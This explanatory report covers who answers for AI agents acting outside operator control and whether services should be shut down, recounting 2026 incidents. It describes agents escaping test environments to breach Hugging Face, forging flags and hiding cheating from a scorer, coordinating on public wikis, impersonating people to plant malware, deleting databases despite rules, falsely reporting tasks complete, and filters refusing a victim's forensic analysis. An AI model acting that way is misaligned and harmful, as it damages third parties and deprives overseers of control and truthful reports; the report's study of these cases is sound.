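# Who answers when an AI agent acts outside its operator's control, and whether the service should be shut down

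## What an AI agent is, who runs it, and what losing control of it means

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out many steps towards a goal without anyone approving each one. Businesses use agents to repair software, answer customers, sort mail and place orders. Because an agent acts on working computer systems, its mistakes can destroy data or affect strangers, whereas a chatbot's mistake is only a wrong answer. In 2026 agents broke into other organisations' systems, deleted a customer's data and sent a false report to the police, though nobody had told them to. Two members of the US House of Representatives unveiled a bill on shutting down AI systems days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed one such break-in (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Lawyers and legislators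 disagree about who should answer for such acts and whether the company concerned should take its service offline.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. Software around the model, often called a scaffold, turns some of that output into action. The user states a goal, and the model produces a plan and then a tool call, which is a request to open a file, for example, or run a command. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input, which the model uses to produce another request. This loop runs until the agent reaches the goal, stops without reaching it or requests help, which can take hundreds of rounds on a long task.

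In an invented example, a bookshop's website stops letting customers log in, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent reads the error log, which points to damaged login records. It tries to repair one and gets an error. It then deletes the whole data store that holds the records, which nobody has approved, and builds a new one. Logins to the bookshop work again. But the bookshop rents space on a server it shares with a florist, and the deleted data store also held the florist's records, so the florist's customers have lost their accounts.

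The arrangement is deliberate. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. An owner who had to check every command would need the time and skill to do most of the repair herself. Reed and colleagues also see a clear risk that people who must sign off an AI's proposals will approve them without properly considering them.

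The developer, the company that trains the model, cannot list what the agent will do either. Its engineers never wrote a rule about damaged login records. Training adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model's output scores well on examples and exercises. Any tendency to delete first or ask first comes from training, and engineers cannot read it in the weights as they could read an instruction in an ordinary program. They learn how a model behaves mostly by testing it, and they can test only a sample of the situations it will face.

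Small changes in an agent's situation can greatly affect whether it takes unauthorised actions. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five models through 1,800 simulated work tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release. They varied the urgency of the task, whether a forbidden action was available, and whether the text the model received still contained the rules against it. Rules can drop out when a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in and the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a summary, which may keep the goal but lose the prohibitions. When the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available, the rate of unauthorised actions reached 55% across six kinds of task and 62% across ten others, although the model always had a permitted way to finish. Restoring the rules in those ten reduced the rate to zero.

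The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so their figures measure what agents do once a rule is missing, not how often a scaffold loses one in ordinary use. Still, the same models with the same goals behaved well or badly depending on a summary that the user would probably never see.

### Who can prevent a bad step

The deployer is a business that uses the developer's model in its own product or operations, and the user gives the agent its task. A third party is a person or organisation that is harmed but had no dealings with the agent or whoever ran it. The "operator" is whoever is running the agent when it acts, which means the developer during a test and a deployer or user in ordinary service. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a developer sells its own agent. Terms also vary between texts. Reed and colleagues point out that in the European Union's AI Act the developer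 is a "provider" and the user is a "deployer".

Suppose the bookshop's owner bought her agent from a software firm, which built it on a developer's model. The developer could not have known about the florist, but it could have trained the model to check who else uses a data store before deleting it, or to stop and ask before any irreversible step.

The software firm, as deployer, wrote the scaffold, so it could have required approval for every deletion or had the scaffold take a backup first. It also controlled the summaries. In a further comparison by Ying and colleagues, there were no violations when summaries kept the prohibitions, but there were violations in 87% of runs when summaries left them out.

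The owner could have forbidden deletions in her instructions. She could also have given the agent access only to the bookshop's own files. This follows the old security principle of least privilege, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends for agents. The florist could have done little more than keep a backup, since it did not know the agent existed.

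*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which these influences combined. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines, in some cases with administrator rights. One agent was under pressure to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program altogether, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The model came up with this clumsy remedy, and the permissions the researchers had granted allowed the agent to carry it out.

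Knowledge is split among developers, deployers and users in much the same way as control. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' common failures but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically able than developers. Users understand their own business best but may never hear of a weakness that a developer or deployer has found. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined, so nobody knows of them beforehand.

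### The four abilities that make up control

Controlling an agent means being able to direct it, foresee what it may do, stop it, and reconstruct afterwards what happened. An operator can lose any one of these abilities and keep the others.

Directing an agent means getting it to do what its operator wants, within the limits the operator has set. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing.

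Reed and colleagues consider agents less predictable than employees because agents' output does not come from human-like reasoning. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for the view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. That seems right about specific errors. No one at the software firm could have predicted the loss of a florist's login records, but anyone there could have predicted that an agent that could delete things would eventually delete the wrong one. How much this difference matters depends on how specific a prediction the law requires.

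Someone can stop an agent only if they notice the problem in time and have the means to intervene. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Politico reported on, would require large AI companies to be able to halt a model's output, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. None of these powers would restore records that an agent had already deleted. Stix and colleagues therefore treat the difficulty of preventing an AI system from acting further separately from the difficulty of interrupting a harmful process it has already started.

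Investigators cannot rely on an agent's own account to reconstruct what it did. A model will produce a plausible explanation of its conduct on request, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation may have no connection to the truth. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues documented, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Investigators therefore need logs that the agent cannot alter. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that received an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of its operation. Good logs can establish what an agent did, but it is much harder to establish why.

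### What "loss of control" means

People use "loss of control" both for the failure of any of these abilities and for something far worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for policymakers, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the AI Act, defines it more broadly, covering risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the Code's full definition.

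Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to the wiped database. The incident counts as loss of control under the Code because the user could not reliably direct the agent, and the Code's "or" means that the failure of one ability is enough. It does not count under the Safety Report's wording, because regaining control was simple.

Statements that loss of control remains remote nearly always concern the research sense, in which humanity loses control of AI. The International AI Safety Report describes early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but below the level that would allow this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains the same judgement, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports weak plausibility for most of the components that such a scenario would need.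 These findings are of little use in judging whether an agent could cause a smaller loss, such as that of a florist's records.

American legislators have not settled on a meaning for loss of control. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful models, treats it as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and does not define loss of control. The July 2026 text of the federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has since changed, did not require injury and did not define the term either.

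The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control as a model pursuing, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition fits agents awkwardly, because the bookshop's agent pursued the goal it was given but used the wrong means. The bill's examples would cover some errors of that sort, such as disobeying an instruction in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting. It is also unclear how the exclusion for testing would apply if an agent under test reached computers outside the test environment, the closed-off system in which developers try out a model. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, has a broader definition that includes an AI system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, and would probably cover the florist's case.

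For accidents of this kind, the most useful sense of losing control is a middle one, in which an agent acts against its operator's intention and the operator cannot, for a time, notice or stop it. Most such accidents would fall in the lowest of the three grades that Stix and colleagues propose. They call this grade deviation, and it can include a great deal of harm because its upper limit is roughly $1.4 billion in losses.

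### The legal ideas involved

A court deciding who should pay for the florist's losses would probably start from four older ideas.

A person intends harm if they mean to cause it or know that their actions are practically certain to cause it. The bookshop's owner intended a repair. An agent is not a legal person, so the court would look for a human or company with the necessary intention.

A person is liable for negligence when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care as well as for their wilful acts, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary in its analysis of an earlier AI bill. The florist would have to show, for instance, that the software firm should have expected mistaken deletions and did too little about them.

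Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm it caused, however much care it took. Courts in many countries apply it to dangerous activities such as blasting, and to some defective products. Under such a rule, the florist could win even if the software firm had tested its agent thoroughly.

An employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. Like an employee, an agent takes a goal from someone else and works out how to achieve it. Reed and colleagues doubt that the resemblance is close enough, partly because an agent's tolerance for risk may be very different from its user's, and the user cannot easily detect or correct the difference. Unlike an agent, an employee is also a person whom the florist could sue.

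*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the law could make some agents answerable themselves. Maritime law offers a precedent, since a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. The proposal fits best where an agent has no traceable owner. A commercial agent usually has several companies behind it, and the difficulty is deciding which of them should answer for it.

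After an agent causes harm that nobody asked for, the first question is whether the developer, the deployer or the user must answer for it, and whether that party must pay only if it was careless. The second is whether the service should stop. The company could take it offline until it meets stated conditions (a suspension), end it for good (a shutdown), or remove some of its abilities, such as open internet access, and keep the rest running (a restriction).

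## What AI agents did without instruction in 2026

Most of the serious incidents that became known in 2026 happened while someone was testing a model. In these cases, the operator was the developer or an outside tester, and the third parties were companies, volunteers and public bodies that did not know about the test. The best-documented case is from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Disclosures of other cases followed over the next three months, and an agent's false report to the police became public in October. Fewer incidents happened in services open to the public, where agents deleted the files of people using them for ordinary work.

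### The test OpenAI was running

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company measures this before a release to decide which safeguards a model needs. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the model must find a flaw in a piece of software, exploit it, and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution.

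OpenAI chose to run the test with reduced safeguards. In its first public statement, the company said it did so because it wanted to estimate the most a model could do, and the filters in its public products stop models from pursuing high-risk attacks (OpenAI, 2026). It relied instead on a test environment that was supposed to keep the models off the open internet.

The ExploitGym runs also lacked other protections that OpenAI uses elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the versions of its models that customers use come with standing instructions and an automatic reviewer of risky actions. OpenAI also monitors much of its internal work with software that reads a model's "chain of thought", the text in which the model works through its next step. The filters had to be removed because a model that refuses to attack anything cannot show how skilled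 it is, but monitoring would not have changed the scores.

OpenAI later estimated that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which were missing from the test, could reduce the models' tendency to compromise the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

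The exact wording of the agents' instructions is still not public. OpenAI left the prompt out of its August report, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The general instruction was to solve the tasks, and no published account suggests that anyone told the agents to target Hugging Face.

### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

On 8 July, some agents that were stuck on their tasks reached the internet. One of them started a message board where agents in separate test environments could leave notes for one another. OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone.

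Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and they spent much of the following days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

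Most of the agents already had their flags, which changes OpenAI's first public account that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The attack also did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had found the flag.

On 9 July an agent took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and agents then used it as a base. On 10 July another agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The internal prototype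 accounted for most of this activity. METR and Redwood estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month, accounted for roughly 5%. Its agents copied some private test data to a public page.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the whole attack, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). One of the company's engineers pointed out that the agent ran every destructive command in a mode that only simulates the result. OpenAI also found that its agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read the other two.

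Agents with the same training behaved differently in the same test. OpenAI published extracts from a model's reasoning that described Hugging Face as probably outside the task. In one case the agent held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and then carried on. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

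### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, specifically the local police according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

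Safeguards on other developers' models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face submitted the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models refused much of the work because their filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone preparing one. The company switched to a freely downloadable Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security team to unusual activity on the company's research systems, where agents had just gained administrator access to a group of machines. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI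 publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

That first statement credited OpenAI's own security team with discovering the activity. The dates in the technical report support this only in a narrow sense. The alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. The alert concerned a different set of machines. OpenAI had also seen warning signs since late May.

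In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed the four outside accounts and described the main model as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its researchers. On 29 July the company added that it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike and had brought in METR and Redwood Research. The full technical report and the outside assessment appeared on 26 August.

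METR and Redwood's outside assessment covered only the agents' behaviour during one week, under the terms of their agreement with OpenAI. They took no payment and worked from about 1,300 records of agents' runs, which included the agents' reasoning. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach or the planned remedies, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Independent researchers have therefore confirmed how the agents behaved, but the account of how OpenAI supervised them comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

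### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on 19 July. The next day it blocked the test and cut most of the research environment's connections to the outside. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff found one more saved version from the same family still in use on systems OpenAI controlled and shut that down too.

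OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI tightened its rules for responding to alerts as well. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

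OpenAI stated that the incident did not affect the availability of its products. The company suspended research, which delayed its own development schedule.

### OpenAI's agents on other people's websites

While the July incident was still under investigation, OpenAI knew of another that it had not disclosed. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, its agents began posting on 24 May on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for years. A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started to clean up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and when the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names that would sort last. The activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst at the start of July, presumably because OpenAI ended the runs.

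SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions, and in some posts they discussed how to attack the wiki or impersonate its moderators.

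Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking abilities, but Willison thinks their task was web research under a time limit, in which they could read websites but were not meant to write to them. His reading seems more likely because it explains why the agents left one another answers about public statistics. If he is right, agents can intrude on third parties without being told to attack anything.

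The public learned of this on 4 September, when outside researchers published their findings and Reuters reported them. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. According to Satter, who covered the story for Reuters, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Unnamed employees told Reuters that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. OpenAI argued in its statement that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events, but did not say when it had learned of the wiki (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). About three months passed between the moderator's discovery and any public explanation of who had been filling the site.

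On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported a longer list of affected sites in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Later that month, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour and a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had taken public information from two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of the Commission's credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to the Commission's data. It was notifying organisations as its review continued.

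An outside investigation found more aggressive conduct. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website on 17 June, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt to get past its normal limits. The requests matched a question from a published test of web research, and the agents were apparently trying to find out which of four states had the most school counsellors per pupil who reported racial harassment. The department found no effect on its website or databases, and the researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

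It is less certain who ran all of these agents. More than 10,000 of the Education Department requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI. Failed attempts on Canada's national archive in May and June used similar methods, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to the company.

On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also complained that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that this was not a successful hack, and that the party that discovered the activity also had to deal with the load.

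### Tests by Anthropic and outside testers

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its own. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organisations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026), the intrusions happened earlier in the year and nobody detected them at the time.

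Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributed the Anthropic cases to human error and judged them less serious than OpenAI's. Human error also contributed to a case that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, had set up a simulated attack on an invented company but mistakenly left the models with internet access. The models broke into a real website that had the same name as the invented company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that the case closely resembled one of Anthropic's.

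In this kind of incident, the agent does roughly what its operator asked, to a target the operator never meant to expose. The victim is no better off, but the mistake is much easier to trace to a person than the one at Hugging Face, where agents worked for days to get past the limits around them.

Other models also escaped during tests. The day before OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face intrusion, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, KQED reported. KQED also described an April case in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than the researcher had asked. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during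 testing.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident days after OpenAI's admission. It examined 122 test runs and found 19 cases, spread over 10 runs, in which an agent had acted beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Most of the cases came from one agent pursuing one line of activity between 25 and 28 July, so the count overstates how many separate things went wrong.

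That agent tried to insert a malicious change into a real open-source project, one whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. According to Constantin (2026), *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, the agent researched the project's maintainers and created accounts based on real people to lobby one of them to approve the change. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered the record of its changes to look harmless. It then used a second account to vouch for itself. The institute said it had never before seen an AI system deceive a real person so seriously outside a laboratory without being prompted to.

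The institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the activity ended. It had worked with GitHub to remove what the agent left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with.

As operator, the institute had made some of the same choices that OpenAI made in its own test. Out-Law News reported that the institute had disabled some of the two developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and that it listed this among five factors that may have contributed. In a reply quoted by CNN (2026), Anthropic described the conditions as deliberately permissive, said that the models had received no specific restrictions on how to use the internet, and said that it saw no evidence of an escape from a secure environment. This is a fair objection to calling the incident an escape, but a weaker answer to the deception, because permission to use the internet does not imply permission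 to impersonate people.

The table sets out the main incidents in testing.

| Incident | Who ran the agents | What they were told to do | What they did | Who was affected | When people noticed and learned of it | What the operator stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Solve hacking tasks in a closed environment | Broke into 41 servers; took credentials, some data and four code repositories | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, holders of accounts on other services | Hugging Face noticed within days and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and said so on 21 July | Ended the test, locked away the prototype, paused some training, extended monitoring |
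| German wiki, May to July | OpenAI | Probably web research | Made 17,000 to 18,000 posts, sharing answers and ways around restrictions | The wiki's moderator and users | Moderator noticed on 2 June; researchers published on 4 September; OpenAI confirmed on 5 September | Probably ended the runs on 22 June; later introduced a disclosure framework |
| US government websites, June and other dates | OpenAI, in the cases it has confirmed | Look up public information | Sent very large numbers of requests to one site, with one failed hacking attempt | No damage found | Public on 25 September, 100 days after the Education Department requests | Began notifying organisations as its review continued |
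| Three organisations, earlier in 2026 | Anthropic | Complete cybersecurity tests | Broke into outside systems | The three organisations | Unnoticed until a later review; public on 30 July | Reviewed more than 141,000 runs |
| Open-source project, 25 to 28 July | UK AI Security Institute | Complete cybersecurity tests | Invented identities and tried to plant malicious code | The project's maintainers and other GitHub users | Public on 4 August | Removed the traces with GitHub and notified users |

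### Incidents in public service

When an agent available to the public malfunctions, the first person harmed is usually its user. In July, users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had deleted their files, and in some cases entire working databases, without their consent. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, classes this as realised harm to users and their businesses and mentions that OpenAI had warned of such risks. Software wrote the entry from press coverage, so it is better evidence that the deletions happened than of how many there were. In a similar case, an agent deleted data at a company called PocketOS.

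These losses make OpenAI's hundredfold figure less reassuring. The figure measures how much the production version's software and instructions reduced attacks on infrastructure in one test. The customers who lost their databases were presumably using a version with those protections.

The victims' positions also differ. A customer has a contract with the company that supplies the agent, has usually accepted its terms, and can see at once that the files are gone. Hugging Face had not agreed to any part of OpenAI's test, and for four days after its own announcement it could not have said who was responsible.

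### Incidents that nobody has reported

OpenAI's largest cases came to light mainly through outsiders: the victim in the Hugging Face case, independent researchers in the wiki case, and Wikimedia in the case involving its own servers. These cases don't show that outsiders catch most incidents. Anyone can find what an agent posts on a public wiki, but an agent that enters a private system may leave evidence only in the developer's records. Anthropic's three intrusions went unnoticed until the company searched its records.

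The public record of AI agent incidents depends heavily on what developers choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 21 incidents from documents Anthropic published alongside its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or kept private.

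Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has asked OpenAI how many times its models have accessed the internet without authorisation during training or testing. In a follow-up letter after the August reports, he wrote that the company had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but had declined to describe or count it.

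## Whether someone directed the agent or the developer lost control of it

In its technical report, OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face as unintended, a by-product of its agents' attempts to solve the test. A developer that gives this explanation faces a dilemma:

1. When an agent does harm, either a person directed the harmful act or nobody did.
2. If a person directed it, that person answers for it.
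3. If nobody directed it, the developer has lost control of its product.
4. A developer that has lost control of a product should not be running it.
5. So either a person answers for the act, or the developer should not be running the product.
6. In neither case can the developer say that the agent did it and leave the matter there.

Whether someone directed an agent's act depends on what directing means. If it means choosing the specific act, nobody directs most of what an agent does. The bookshop's owner didn't choose to have the agent read the error log or delete the florist's records, yet it would be odd to say the developer lost control as soon as the agent opened the log. If directing only means setting the goal that led to the act, somebody directs nearly everything agents do, and the lost-control side of the dilemma hardly ever applies.

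The argument also assumes that the developer is running the agent. That was true in OpenAI's test, where the company had nobody else to blame. At the bookshop, the owner was running the agent on a software firm's scaffold, so any loss of control was partly theirs.

### The agent as a tool

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, argued at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that someone always directed the agent. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports his main comparison, which is that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson also promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. He added that when AI companies had claimed that a system slipped out of human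 control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

The argument is strongest when it covers an agent's power as well as its instructions. An agent can do only what people have equipped it to do. Somebody chose the model, connected it to tools, issued its credentials and decided whether it needed approval, which is why Brinsa calls autonomy an engineered condition. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's instructions also support Ferguson. The company told its agents to break into software and removed the filters that would have made them refuse, though it did not choose the victim. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made much the same point to Scientific American: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He said it did so by cheating.

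Ferguson's view is weak when applied to ordinary service, where the "someone" who instructs the tool is usually the customer. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake product reviews. By Brinsa's account, he held that a provider is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law. Combined with the comparison to a tool, this would place most of the responsibility on users. A customer who asked for a repair and lost a database would count as having directed the deletion, which is hard to accept.

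### The word "rogue"

Others share Ferguson's complaint about language. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. Brinsa objects that the word makes software sound like an employee who ignored company policy, so the company looks like a bystander to its own product.

The critics are right about the effect of the word "rogue", but it is less clear that companies depend on it. Headline writers use it freely, and a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" in the autumn. In its technical report, OpenAI prefers "unexpected" and "unintended". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to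 solve hard tasks. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour departs from what its developer or users want. "Misaligned" is a worse excuse than "rogue", because the developer trained the model. But it describes something real, and if the word "rogue" were banned, OpenAI would still have to explain an attack that nobody had ordered.

### The case that OpenAI lost control

Several researchers reached the opposite conclusion from Ferguson. Booth reported that observers saw the attack as the first real-world loss-of-control scenario. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wanted better containment but also preparation in case even the best practices are not good enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment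 problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

On this view, the agents were unlike tools because they left the environment they were supposed to stay in, recruited other agents and faked the record of their work. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time, and that it was impossible to patch every opening a creative AI could find.

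Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put more of the blame on OpenAI. She used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which are often physically cut off from the internet. OpenAI's test environment had a permitted connection to another service, so in her view it was never truly sealed. If she is right, OpenAI did not have the control it is said to have lost. This is a more serious charge against the company than Hobbhahn's, because leaving a test environment unsealed is a decision, while a model's unexpected skill may be bad luck. Still, losing control is not enough to justify suspending a service without a further argument about risks and drawbacks.

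### A goal with the means left open

A third answer is that in the usual case, nobody directed the agent to do what it did and the developer did not lose control of it. A person sets a goal, and the agent picks a means that nobody intended or ruled out. This risk is built into the solution autonomy that Reed and colleagues describe. The same search for a method can lead an agent to make a clever repair or to delete a data store without being told to.

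In *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, Kervin (2026) applied this to the Hugging Face case, arguing that the models broke into a company to cheat on a test, but that nobody had told them not to.

The description fits the bookshop better than it fits the best-known incidents of 2026, where people had forbidden at least part of what the agents did. In late April a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test copy of the systems of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent had explicit safety rules, but when it ran into a problem with a login credential, it took an access key from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. This took about nine seconds, according to Brinsa. Afterwards the agent wrote a confession listing the rules it had broken.

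OpenAI's agents may also have had a relevant rule. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* had the impression that ExploitGym's instructions included a threat to fail any agent that used an approach other than the intended flaw. OpenAI has not published the prompt, but if the reader is right, Kervin's line needs a qualification. Even so, a rule about scoring gives an agent more reason to hide how it got an answer than to leave other companies alone, and these agents did try to hide it.

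The usual case doesn't quite fit the third answer. The person sets a goal and some limits, and the agent chooses a means that the limits don't mention or fail to prevent.

### Testing the answers on Hugging Face

Control over an agent consists of being able to direct it, foresee what it may do, stop it and reconstruct what happened. Assessing the Hugging Face attack against each of these four abilities gives different results.

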